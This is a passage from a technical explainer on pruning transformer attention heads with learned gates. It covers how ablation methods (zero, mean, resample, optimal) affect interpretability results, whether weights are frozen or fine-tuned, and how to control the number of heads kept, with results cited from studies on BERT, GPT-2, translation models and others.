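| head 2 closed | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 5) | (1, 6) |
| both closed | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0, 7) | (7, 8) |

Closing head 2 takes 6 away from the second entry, but the layer's final output drops by only 2, because the MLP now adds 5 instead of 1. Head 2 adds nothing to the first entry, which is 1 in both cases. Without head 2, though, the vector is shorter, so the norm divides by 1 instead of 5, and the first entry reaches the MLP five times as large. In a real model the stream has hundreds or thousands of entries, and one head usually changes its length much less. Still, the size of a head's vector doesn't reliably predict the effect of closing the head.

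Some models lack this dependence within a layer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J runs its attention and MLP sublayers in parallel. With that arrangement, the MLP in the example would receive $\operatorname{norm}(x) = (1.4, 0.2)$ and add 7 regardless of the gates. Closing head 2 would change the layer's output from (1, 14) to (1, 8), and the difference, (0, 6), is exactly the head's own contribution.

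### Whether a layer with no open heads is skipped

When every gate in a layer is closed, the sum over heads is zero, so $x' = x$. The residual connection, which is the "$x\,+$" at the start of the formula, carries the stream past the attention sublayer unchanged. Some models, including GPT-2, also add a fixed bias vector after summing the heads. The gates don't remove this bias, so in those models $x'$ is $x$ plus the bias.

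In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on grammatical tasks, then froze the weights and learned gates for the attention heads, of which there were usually 48. They write that when all the heads in a layer are closed, "that particular layer is skipped" and its inputs pass unchanged to the next layer.

Closing every gate in a layer skips the attention sublayer, but it doesn't skip the whole layer unless the MLP is removed too. In the last row of the table, the MLP still turns (7, 1) into (7, 8), whereas a skipped layer would have returned (7, 1). Ahuja and colleagues describe gates only on heads, so closing them would not stop the MLP. Perhaps they mean just the attention sublayer when they write "layer". Voita and colleagues are more careful in a footnote, which describes the residual connection as the only remaining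 connection to the previous layer. That is true even when the MLP is running, because the MLP gets its input through the same connection.

A mask over attention heads leaves a layer's MLP sublayer in place even when it closes every head, so the layer may still affect the output. In GPT-2, according to Zhang and Nanda, the first MLP sublayer has a large influence on the output whatever the task. It would be badly wrong to call the first layer unused because a mask closed all its heads. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave BERT's MLP sublayers gates, so training could have removed entire layers, but it never closed an MLP gate.

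In some architectures, closing all the heads in a layer leaves nothing else in that layer to run. *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses a transformer with no separate MLP sublayers. Instead, each head has extra trained keys and values that do not depend on the text and take the place of the MLP.

Post-norm models, such as BERT and the original 2017 transformer, need a further correction. They normalise after each addition:

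$$x' = \operatorname{norm}\Big(x + \sum_h g_h\, c^h\Big), \qquad x'' = \operatorname{norm}(x' + \operatorname{MLP}(x')) .$$

In a post-norm model, closing every gate in a layer doesn't quite skip the attention sublayer, because $x$ still passes through the norm, giving $x' = \operatorname{norm}(x)$. If the norm only rescaled vectors, this would change nothing, since $x$ has already been through the norm at the end of the previous layer. But each norm also multiplies the entries by its own learned gains. For example, a norm with gains 1 and 0.5 turns $x = (1.4, 0.2)$ into $(1.4, 0.1)$.

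### Losing the route between positions

Only attention heads move information between positions, so a layer with every gate closed can still transform the information already at each position but can't bring in information from other positions.

Heads in other layers may compensate, but some computations need several attention steps in sequence. In the sentence about Mary and John, an earlier head must detect that "John" occurs twice before a later head can use this to choose "Mary". If all heads in earlier layers were closed, each position would hold information only about its own token and its place in the text. The later head could still copy a name to the final position, but it would have no information about which name was repeated.

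Late layers may depend less on attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tested this kind of removal on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. At the last token position, they replaced the output of every attention sublayer after a chosen depth with a constant, and left the MLPs running. When they replaced the outputs from about layer 35 onwards, the loss measuring the difference from the full model's predictions was below 0.01, so by that depth the last position already had nearly everything it needed from the rest of the text. They had trained the constants to keep this loss low, and zeros would probably have done worse.

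The same experiment gives some idea of how much the MLPs contribute in layers like these. Li and Janson compared their method with the tuned lens, which replaces all the later layers with one trained linear map. The tuned lens has far more trainable parameters, but its loss did not fall below 0.01 at any depth.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

A head's contribution $c$ can be split into its average over some dataset, $\mu$, and the part that varies with the input, $c - \mu$. The average is added on every input, so it works like a bias term, and the later layers learned their weights with it present. Closing an ordinary gate removes both parts.

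Mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes only the varying part. Resample ablation substitutes the contribution that the same head makes on another, randomly chosen input. Either can be built into a gate by writing

$$g\,c + (1-g)\,r ,$$

where $r$ is the replacement. The hard concrete distribution and the penalty stay as they were, and setting $r = 0$ gives back the ordinary gate. With a nonzero constant as the replacement, a layer whose gates are all closed adds the sum of the constants to the stream, so its attention sublayer is no longer skipped.

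The three methods disturb the sublayer's output by different amounts. Let $V = \mathbb{E}\|c - \mu\|^2$ be the variance of the contribution. The expected squared change from closing one head is

$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + V, \qquad \text{mean: } V, \qquad \text{resample: } 2V .$$

Replacing a head's output with a resampled one produces twice the expected squared error of replacing it with the mean, because the resampled output also varies, independently of the current input.

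If a head adds almost the same vector to every input, its $V$ is near zero, so a gate with mean replacement can close and save $\lambda$ while barely raising the loss. An ordinary gate, which replaces the head's output with zero, stays open if removing that vector would raise the loss by more than $\lambda$. In that case the two methods produce different masks from the same model. Both can be right, because the head carries almost no information about the particular input but the model works badly without its output. In the two-entry example, if head 2 contributes (0, 5) on average, mean ablation gives a final output of about (1, 7.2), which is closer to the intact (1, 8) than the (1, 6) that zero ablation gives.

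Shim and colleagues dealt with the shift differently, by multiplying the output of the open heads by the ratio of total heads to open heads. With four of eight heads closed, for example, the output of the other four would be doubled. Without this step, the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1.25 from 24.85. However, they were also retraining the weights. In a frozen model that someone wants to explain, scaling up the open heads would change the model being studied.

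### How much the replacement changes the results

The squared change measures only the effect on the sublayer's own output. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm further on. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing is the insertion of false information. A spoofing replacement may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the output of other components and produce a combination that never arose in training. An ablation measures both effects together, although only deletion bears on whether a head matters.

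Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that least damages the model's predictions, found by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

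The test covered the heads and MLP sublayers of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context consistent, but someone has to design suitable sentence pairs for each task.

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
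|---|---|---|
| zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as ablation with the best constant. It also has the lowest correlation in the table by a wide margin, so it doesn't inflate every component's damage equally and can change their ranking.

The choice of replacement also affects how good a whole circuit looks. A circuit is a set of components and connections offered as an explanation of how a model does a task. With mean, resample or counterfactual replacement, Li and Janson found circuits for the Mary-and-John task that had fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than one researchers had earlier worked out by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one. So the hand-built circuit looks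 poor or fairly good depending on what replaces the removed parts. Optimal ablation's constants contain nothing about the individual input, but training fits them to the task, and a large set of them trained together might supply some of the performance attributed to the circuit.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured the faithfulness of the same hand-built circuit, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Resampling the heads outside the circuit gave systematically lower faithfulness than replacing them with means. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of examples used to compute the means. This may be because an average over $n$ random examples is itself noisy, which makes the expected squared change $V(1 + 1/n)$. That equals the resampling value at $n = 1$ and approaches the mean-ablation value as $n$ grows. The experiment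 drew its replacements from sentences with unrelated names, which adds a constant to the formula but does not remove the term that shrinks with $n$.

More recent evidence is more favorable to zero ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe zero as an arbitrary value, but they used it in their main experiments and then repeated those experiments with mean values. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, removing the components that mattered for one task and measuring accuracy on that task or another. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the study's conclusions held under both.

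This conflicts with the GPT-2 result less than it may seem to. Accuracy is a coarse measure, and removing a large group of important components tends to ruin it with either replacement. Many of the components were also MLP sublayers, which made up more than 93% of the circuits that one of Li and Subramani's two scoring methods found in the Gemma models. They also removed a small circuit from an otherwise intact model, whereas a learned mask may close most of the heads, so the differences between replacements can add up more.

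There is still no standard method for replacing the output of ablated components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside the circuit with means, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples it. The first paper scores faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is the performance with everything ablated. The zero point also depends on the replacement, so scores from different methods are hard to compare even when the circuit is the same. For learned gates, the safest check is to evaluate the finished mask with more than one replacement. If a set of heads performs well only with the replacement used in training, part of its performance may come from that replacement.

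### Knock-on effects on later heads

Closing an early head also changes where later heads attend, because their queries and keys come from the residual stream. Write the stream at position $i$ as $r_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the early head's contribution. Leaving out the norm and the scaling factor, the score that a later head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$(r_i + e_i)\, W_Q W_K^{\top} (r_j + e_j)^{\top} ,$$

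which expands into four terms. Closing the early head deletes the three that contain $e_i$ or $e_j$. It may change the fourth as well, through the sublayers in between.

Suppose a later head gives "Mary" an attention score of 3 and "John" a score of 1, and 2 of the 3 points for "Mary" come from an early head's signal that "John" is the repeated name. A softmax over those two positions puts 88% of the attention on "Mary". Closing the early head's gate lowers the score for "Mary" to 1, so the attention splits evenly. The later head now copies an equal mixture of the two names, even though its own gate is fully open and its weights haven't changed.

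Zhang and Nanda observed something close to this in GPT-2 small, though they added random noise to the vector for the second "John" instead of closing a head. On clean sentences, the three heads that copy the answer to the final position put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With the noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other one.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the earlier heads that normally steer the copying heads. This recovered only about half of the score gap between the two names, but it recovered the whole gap when they had swapped one name for another instead of adding noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training, and they have the same concern about ablations, though they call their evidence tentative. Their experiments don't compare zero with mean ablation, so they don't show which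 is better for pruning. They do show that unaltered heads can behave quite differently when their inputs change.

A head's role and importance can change as other heads are removed. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) criticises pruning methods that rely on fixed importance scores for this reason. Trained gates avoid part of this problem because training adjusts them all together, but the mask still doesn't show what the surviving heads do. A head that attends to the previous word in the full model may attend elsewhere in the subnetwork, so anyone describing the subnetwork should recompute the attention patterns with the mask applied.

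A head can also look harmful even though other heads depend on it. Bhaskar and colleagues found heads in BERT that detect shallow cues, such as words shared between two sentences. A model that relies on those cues alone fails on test sentences designed to mislead it, but removing the heads from the full model sharply lowered performance on those same sentences. They take this to mean that later heads use the simple features to compute the right answer.

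### When closed gates save computation

Closing a gate saves computation only once the matrices of its head are deleted. The MLP sublayers still remain, and Shim and colleagues estimate that these hold roughly two thirds of a transformer's parameters and account for half of its computation, depending on the model and the length of the text. In Transformer-XL, a standard language model of the time, deleting half of the heads leaves about 73% of the arithmetic operations and 81% of the parameters. If the savings stay proportional, deleting every head would still leave about 46% of the operations. In Shim and colleagues' own architecture, which has no separate MLPs, deleting half of the heads halves both the operations and the parameters.

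If every head in a layer of a pre-norm model is closed with zero ablation, the programmer can delete the whole attention sublayer and its norm, and the model no longer has to store keys and values for that layer when it generates text. Mean and optimal ablation save nearly as much, because the closed heads' constants can be added together once and stored as a single bias vector. If the means differ by token position, as in Li and Subramani's experiments, the model needs one vector for each position. Resample ablation saves nothing, since it requires the closed heads' outputs on a second input.

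## Training the gates with the weights fine-tuned or frozen

Gate training can either fine-tune the model's weights along with the gates or keep the weights frozen. Voita and colleagues trained both together. Interpretability work since then has tended to freeze the weights, as Ahuja and colleagues did with their small grammar models. Both versions use the same gates and penalty, but they support different claims about the original model.

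### Pruning a translation model while its weights change

Voita and colleagues trained transformers to translate from English into Russian, German and French. Each model had six encoder layers and six decoder layers with eight heads per attention sublayer, so the encoder had 48 heads. They ran the pruning experiments on two English–Russian models, one trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and the other on 6 million from film and television subtitles.

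Before pruning, they looked for encoder heads with recognisable functions. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position, in practice the token just before or just after, at least 90% of the time. They called a head syntactic if it linked words in a particular grammatical relation clearly more often than a guess based on the usual distance between such words. In the WMT model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the distance guess. Another head, in the first layer, attended to the rarest word in the sentence.

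They then attached hard concrete gates to the encoder heads of the finished model and resumed training, updating both the gates and the encoder's weights. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of pruned encoder heads. On WMT, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, pruning all but 4 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.25.

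With 17 heads left, the subtitles model still had heads for every function they had identified, and the positional and syntactic heads were pruned last. They concluded that most of the encoder's performance depends on a few specialised heads.

In a further experiment they gated all 144 heads, including those that the decoder uses to read its own output and those it uses to read the encoder's. For comparison, they trained new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. These are the WMT results:

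| Heads left (encoder / decoder / decoder-to-encoder) | Total | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 29.6 | |
| 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

Pruning removed encoder heads first, and even the model with 26 heads lost only 0.7 BLEU. The pruned models beat the ones trained from scratch by up to 0.5 BLEU, so something useful carried over from the original model. The benefit may not have come from the heads, because the MLP sublayers and token vectors carried over too.

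### Functions that drift between heads

As the number of heads fell, some functions "drifted" to other heads; for example, some positional heads began to track syntactic relations. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), which applies the same gates to a summarisation model, describes the method as one that "allows the model to retrain itself".

Weight drift during fine-tuning makes it harder to draw conclusions about the original model. Suppose head A attends to the previous word and head B finds the object of a verb. When B's gate starts to close, translation errors produce a gradient for A's weights as well as for B's gate. As A learns part of B's function, B becomes less useful and its gate closes. The final mask then suggests that the model didn't need B and that A finds objects, although only B found them in the original model.

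The same point in symbols: let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $L(\theta, g)$ the loss with weights $\theta$ and mask $g$. Then

$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta, g) \;\le\; L(\theta_0, g) .$$

A claim about which heads are sufficient in the original model has to be tested with the original weights. If a model translates well with only ten heads after fine-tuning, this shows that some set of weights makes those heads sufficient. With the original weights, the model might translate much worse using the same ten heads.

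Voita and colleagues fixed the decoder to prevent this kind of migration, but it could still happen within the encoder. Their claim about specialised heads also has support from the unpruned models, which they analysed with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique traces a prediction back through the network and divides the credit among its components. A few heads in each layer received far more credit than the rest, and these were mostly the positional heads. Drift is a bigger problem for the head counts, because the figures of 4 and 10 heads come only from encoders whose weights had adapted to pruning.

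Retraining can hide a lot of the damage done by pruning. In *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019) started from a large version of BERT already trained to answer questions about a passage. They froze its weights and trained gates on the attention heads and the hidden units of the MLP sublayers. They then removed the parts whose gates had closed and measured F1, the overlap with the reference answers on a scale up to 100, before and after training the remaining weights for one more epoch.

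| Penalty | Heads removed | MLP units removed | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 84.6 | |
| 1× | 44.0% | 48.1% | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| 2× | 53.1% | 64.9% | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| 3× | 57.6% | 73.7% | 76.8 | 82.4 |
| 4× | 60.1% | 78.4% | 67.8 | 81.5 |

At the highest penalty, the subnetwork with its original weights lost 16.8 points, and retraining recovered 13.7 of them. The retrained score in the last column therefore understates how much the original model used the removed parts. Much of the loss probably came from removing MLP units, because removing 44.3% of the heads alone lowered F1 by only 0.4 without retraining.

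Freezing the weights prevents one head from learning another's function, so closing a head that matters raises the loss and the gradient pushes its gate open again. Each surviving head still applies its original matrices, though closing heads in earlier layers can change its input.

Freezing the weights also means that the gates train against a model that doesn't change. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) studied a related kind of gate, which selects the positions a head can attend to instead of switching the whole head on or off. With the attention weights frozen, trained gates reached a perplexity of 37.29 in each of three runs with different random seeds, compared with 46.8 for random gates. The paper attributes this to preventing the weights and the gates from adapting to each other.

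Freezing the weights gives a lower score at a given size. Li and colleagues compared pruning a finished model with training the weights and gates together, on BERT and a small translation model. Joint training gave better results at almost every level of sparsity. This is a good reason to train both for compression, but not for interpretability.

### The frozen procedure, step by step

With hard concrete gates, the procedure runs as follows.

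1. Freeze every weight. Give each head one trainable number, $\log\alpha$, and start it high enough that the gate is nearly always open.
2. Take a batch of text, draw fresh noise for every gate and compute the gate values.
3. Run the model with each head's output multiplied by its gate, and compute the loss.
4. Add $\lambda$ times the expected number of open gates.
5. Backpropagate and update only the $\log\alpha$ values.
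6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the loss and the number of open gates settle.
7. Set each gate to 0 or 1 and keep it there.
8. Run the fixed mask on held-out data. Compare it with the full model and with random masks that keep the same number of heads.

For GPT-2 small, training only the gates means learning 144 numbers while about 124 million weights stay frozen. Each step still takes a full forward and backward pass, because the gradient must pass through the frozen layers to reach the early gates. McCarley and colleagues trained their gates for at most one pass over the training data and estimated that this was roughly equivalent to one more epoch of fine-tuning. Nam and colleagues report fitting gates in minutes, even on models with billions of parameters.

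The gates usually need a much higher learning rate than the weights. McCarley and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and chose 0.1, which is far above the usual rates for fine-tuning BERT. The optimiser should not apply weight decay to the gate parameters, because decay pulls $\log\alpha$ towards zero, where a gate is most random.

The size of the penalty can also change during training. Shim and colleagues, who trained the weights as well, raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 4,000 iterations. Omitting this gradual increase raised perplexity by 0.12, and starting the gates at a 50% chance of being open instead of 88% raised it by 0.61. They also stopped training the gates after 16,000 of 80,000 iterations, because otherwise heads kept closing. Fine-tuning may be partly responsible, since weights that adapt to the loss of some heads can make others expendable too. Frozen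 weights can't adapt, but it is still worth checking that the number of open gates has levelled off.

### What the loss rewards

The loss in step 3 determines which heads count as useful. The simplest choice is the cross-entropy on the correct answers, which is $-\log q(y)$ when the gated model gives the correct token $y$ a probability of $q(y)$. The main alternative ignores the correct answers and compares the gated model's predictions $q$ with the full model's predictions $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

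$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

The two losses can lead to different gate settings for the same head. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.4, and "Mary" is correct. Closing a head that promotes "John" changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.11, so minimizing it would close the head even without a penalty. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.31, so closing the head lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.31.

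Training on correct answers selects heads that help with the task and closes the gates of heads that hinder it, so the resulting subnetwork can do better than the full model. Nam and colleagues, who used this loss on Llama 3 models, call a head interfering if its gate closes even under a penalty that pushes gates open. When they switched such heads off, the probability of the correct text rose. This loss is good for finding heads that can support an ability, but not for explaining how the model normally behaves, because that behaviour includes the interference.

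Training the gates with a KL divergence loss selects heads that reproduce the full model's predictions, including its mistakes. The loss needs no labelled answers, so it works on any text. It also penalizes changes that are irrelevant to the task. If a head only shifts probability from one wrong answer to another, closing its gate leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but raises the KL divergence. A KL loss would therefore probably keep more heads on a narrow task.

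McCarley and colleagues made the nearest direct comparison. They trained gates with cross-entropy and with a distillation loss, which rewards matching the unpruned model's outputs. They used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on questions that people had typed into Google. At the same $\lambda$, training with the distillation loss removed significantly less of the model. This was expected, but the two losses are on different scales, so the same $\lambda$ doesn't penalize open gates equally relative to each loss. For models of the same size, the distillation loss did not notably improve accuracy. However, they retrained the weights after both kinds of pruning, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy between the masks.

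If every gate is exactly 1 at the start of training, the gated model is the full model, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient with respect to every gate is also zero. Only the penalty then moves the gates. The divergence starts to counteract the penalty on important heads only once some gates have moved away from 1. Hard concrete noise helps because it leaves some gates partly closed in almost every batch.

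### Results in BERT, GPT-Neo and BLOOM

To test whether training the gates is worthwhile, McCarley and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to remove from the smaller version of BERT while keeping its weights fixed. The first closed gates at random. The second used the average size of the gradient at each gate, measured in one pass over the data with every gate open, like Michel and colleagues' sensitivity scores. The third trained hard concrete gates with an L0 penalty. They trained the gates on 90% of the question-answering data and measured F1 on the other 10%, where the full model scored 75.0.

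Removing heads at random made the score collapse quickly. The gradient ranking did better, and the trained gates did best, removing 48% of the heads while lowering the score by less than 5 points. The order was the same for MLP units, and the trained gates could remove 70% of them with a similar drop. The gradient ranking used only scores from the intact model, so it could miss duplicate heads. Recomputing the scores after each removal would make it a stronger baseline, although Li and colleagues found that learned selection also beat a recomputed ranking.

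Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) applied the gates to GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and BLOOM (3 billion), two general-purpose language models that can translate when the prompt contains an instruction or a few examples. They trained the gates on 10,000 lines of English–French text from the European Parliament, computing the loss only on the French sentence. They started each gate at 1, which converged faster and gave better results than starting at a random value or at 0.5. They tried four values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, and 0.01 worked best on validation data.

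At that setting, training closed about 10% of the heads, or roughly 64 of 640 in GPT-Neo and 96 of 960 in BLOOM. Most of the closed heads in GPT-Neo were in the later layers, while those in BLOOM were spread throughout the model. The test sentences came from a different collection, and some tests involved translating into Portuguese, which was not used to train the gates. The BLEU scores below are for gates trained without example translations in the prompt.

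| Test | All heads | Gates, λ = 0.01 | Gates, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, no examples | 18.3 | 20.1 | 21.4 |
| French, five examples | 24.3 | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| Portuguese, no examples | 6.7 | 8.6 | 15.7 |
| Portuguese, five examples | 25.9 | 25.8 | 19.6 |

With the penalty, the gates changed the scores little when the prompt had five examples and raised them slightly when it had none. Without it, the gates could settle at any strength between 0 and 1, and the scores rose and fell much more. Sia and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. A few hundred gates are very few parameters for a language model, but they are enough to fit the peculiarities of a training set. The 6.3-point drop on Portuguese is a good argument for step 8 of the procedure, because it would not have shown up in a test on French alone.

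Sia and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that these models, unlike the translation models that Voita and colleagues pruned, have no small set of specialised translation heads. Sia and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best validation score, whereas Voita and colleagues kept raising the penalty to see how few heads were enough. The 10% figure is the share of heads that closed at that best-scoring $\lambda$, and more might have closed with little loss of quality. Voita and colleagues also let the encoder's weights adapt. A fair comparison would freeze the weights of both kinds of model and plot translation quality against the number of heads left.

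### Controlling how many heads stay open

With a fixed $\lambda$, training determines how many heads stay open, and the researcher can influence that number only indirectly. Sometimes the share of heads removed rises steadily with $\lambda$. In the word-level language model that Shim and colleagues pruned, $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 removed 17.2%, 32.8% and 43.8% of the heads. The same values removed 15.6%, 27.1% and 37.5% in a character-level model with fewer layers, so a given $\lambda$ doesn't remove exactly the same share of heads in different models.

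Li and colleagues had more trouble controlling the number of open heads when they trained BERT's weights and gates together by Voita's method. The number went up and down as $\lambda$ increased. It never exceeded 117 of 144, however small they made $\lambda$, and it fell from 30 to 11 when $\lambda$ went from 0.0009 to 0.0014. This drop seems more likely to have occurred because the heads depended on one another than because 19 heads happened to have almost the same value. Once a few had closed, the others may no longer have reduced the loss enough to offset the L0 penalty. To compare methods with the same number of open heads, the researchers had to reopen or close heads by hand, starting with those whose gates were nearest the cut-off.

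**A Lagrangian target.** Instead of choosing $\lambda$, the researcher can choose the number of heads $K$ and let training find the $\lambda$ that produces it. If $p_h$ is the probability that gate $h$ is open, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\log\alpha}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[L(g)] + \lambda\Big(\sum_h p_h - K\Big).$$

The gates follow the gradient down as before, and after each step $\lambda$ moves up by a small multiple $\eta$ of the excess:

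$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\Big(\sum_h p_h - K\Big)\Big).$$

With 144 heads open, a target of 24 and $\eta = 0.00001$, the first step adds 0.0012 to $\lambda$. It grows until the expected number of open heads reaches 24, and shrinks if the number falls below that. Gallego-Posada and colleagues used this kind of constraint for image classifiers. It requires one complete training run instead of a series of them.

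However, $\lambda$ needs its own learning rate. If $\lambda$ rises faster than the gates can respond, it will be too high when the run reaches the target, and too many heads will close. Firmly closed gates rarely reopen, so the run may not recover even after $\lambda$ falls. Raising $\lambda$ more slowly reduces this risk but takes longer.

A Lagrangian target controls only the expected number of open heads, so the number in a particular mask can differ. If 144 gates were each open independently with probability 1/6, the average would be 24, but the standard deviation would be about 4.5. Unless the gates settle at 0 or 1, the final count also depends on the cut-off for rounding them. In *PASS*, Ding, Jawahar and Lakshmanan (2024) identify sensitivity to this cut-off as a weakness of earlier methods that can limit the pruned model's performance. They propose targets that hold almost surely,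 meaning with probability 1.

Ding and colleagues also clip the learned gates and selectively reopen some of them, to keep heads from closing too early. One version adds a component, the concentrator, intended to speed up inference. On German–English translation and a standard set of language-understanding tests, they report gains over earlier methods of up to 1.33 BLEU, 1.44% in accuracy and 60% in attention speedup. These results measure the quality and speed of the pruned models, not whether the selected heads better explain the original model.

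Li and colleagues remove the penalty and design the gates to keep an exact number of heads. Their method, differentiable subset pruning, gives each head a trainable score $w_h$, adds random noise to it, and keeps the $K$ heads with the highest totals. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing heads one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{w_h}$.

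Picking the highest totals has no useful gradient, so training uses a softened version. Let $r_h^{(1)}$ be the noisy score of head $h$. A softmax over the scores gives each head a share of the first pick. The method then lowers the scores of the heads that received large shares and repeats this until it has made $K$ picks:

$$s_h^{(k)} = \operatorname{softmax}_h\!\big(r^{(k)}/\tau\big), \qquad r_h^{(k+1)} = r_h^{(k)} + \log\big(1 - s_h^{(k)}\big), \qquad g_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_h^{(k)} .$$

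Each softmax sums to 1, so the gates always sum to $K$. Take three heads whose noisy scores correspond to shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let $K = 2$. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the gates are 1.04, 0.69 and 0.27, so a softened gate can slightly exceed 1. At $\tau = 0.1$ they are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.00 to two decimal places, which selects the first two heads. Training starts at a high temperature so that every head receives some gradient, then gradually lowers it. Without this cooling, the selection never settled on a fixed set. In one run with cooling and $K = 12$, it stopped changing after 14,000 steps.

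With the weights trained too, this method reduced BERT from 144 heads to 12 with a loss of 5.5% in accuracy on the sentence-pair test, and a translation model from 72 heads to 4 with a loss of 4.22 BLEU. Voita's method performed about as well until only about a sixth of the heads remained, and then did worse. With the weights frozen, the translation model still scored above 20 BLEU with 24 heads left, while gradient ranking scored about zero with the same number of heads.

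Fixing the number of heads at $K$ makes it easy to compare masks from different tasks or models, since they all have the same size. But the count then doesn't show how many heads a task needs, because a run with $K = 24$ returns 24 heads whether the task needs 5 or 50. Finding that number requires repeating the training for several values of $K$ and seeing where performance falls.

A **straight-through gate** is $b = 1$ if $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\alpha) > 0.5$ and $b = 0$ otherwise in the forward pass, while the backward pass uses the slope of $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\alpha)$. Because the gates are always 0 or 1 in the forward pass, the network in training is always one that could be the final result, and the gates need no rounding at the end.

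The drawback is that the gradient describes the effect of a small change in the gate, but the gate can only be fully open or fully closed. In the earlier example, a head contributes $\tfrac{c}{2}(1-g)^2$ to the loss, so closing its gate raises the loss by $c/2$. But the slope at $g = 1$ is zero, so while the gate is open, the penalty pushes $\alpha$ down unopposed until the gate closes. At $g = 0$ the slope is $-c$, which overstates the benefit of opening the gate by a factor of two, and $\alpha$ climbs back. Such a gate can open and close repeatedly, and its final state depends on when training stops. A KL loss is especially prone to this problem because its slope is zero whenever all the gates are open.

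The method seems to work better in practice than this example suggests. Li and colleagues tested a version that keeps exactly the $K$ highest-scoring heads in the forward pass. It matched their own method on lightly pruned models and was slightly worse once fewer than about a sixth of the heads remained. It has fewer settings to tune and is easier to implement, so they recommend it when the best performance isn't essential.

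Recent interpretability work uses straight-through gates on much larger models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how models with 4 to 12 billion parameters report that someone has tampered with their internal activations. The researchers added a vector to the residual stream at one of ten token positions, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They then trained masks to select exactly 32 heads that would make such reports more or less likely. Instead of closing a selected head, they replaced its output with the same head's output on the same text, from a run with the tampering or from one without it.

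The learned sets changed the reports more than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers did. Thirty-two heads is 3.1% of the Llama model's heads, but the search covered four layers, so the mask selected a quarter of the 128 candidates. Zou and colleagues chose 32 using validation data, so it is not an estimate of how many heads the model uses for these reports.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) sets a limit on the increase in perplexity instead of fixing the number of heads. It uses straight-through gates and a loss that counts only increases beyond that limit.

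## Two grammatical rules found in one model

Gates trained on different data can pick out different subnetworks in the same frozen model, because the data determines what the open heads have to do. Ahuja and colleagues used this to look for two grammatical rules inside one small transformer. Both rules fit every question in the model's training data, but they produce different questions from a kind of statement that the model was never trained to turn into a question.

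### The task and the two rules

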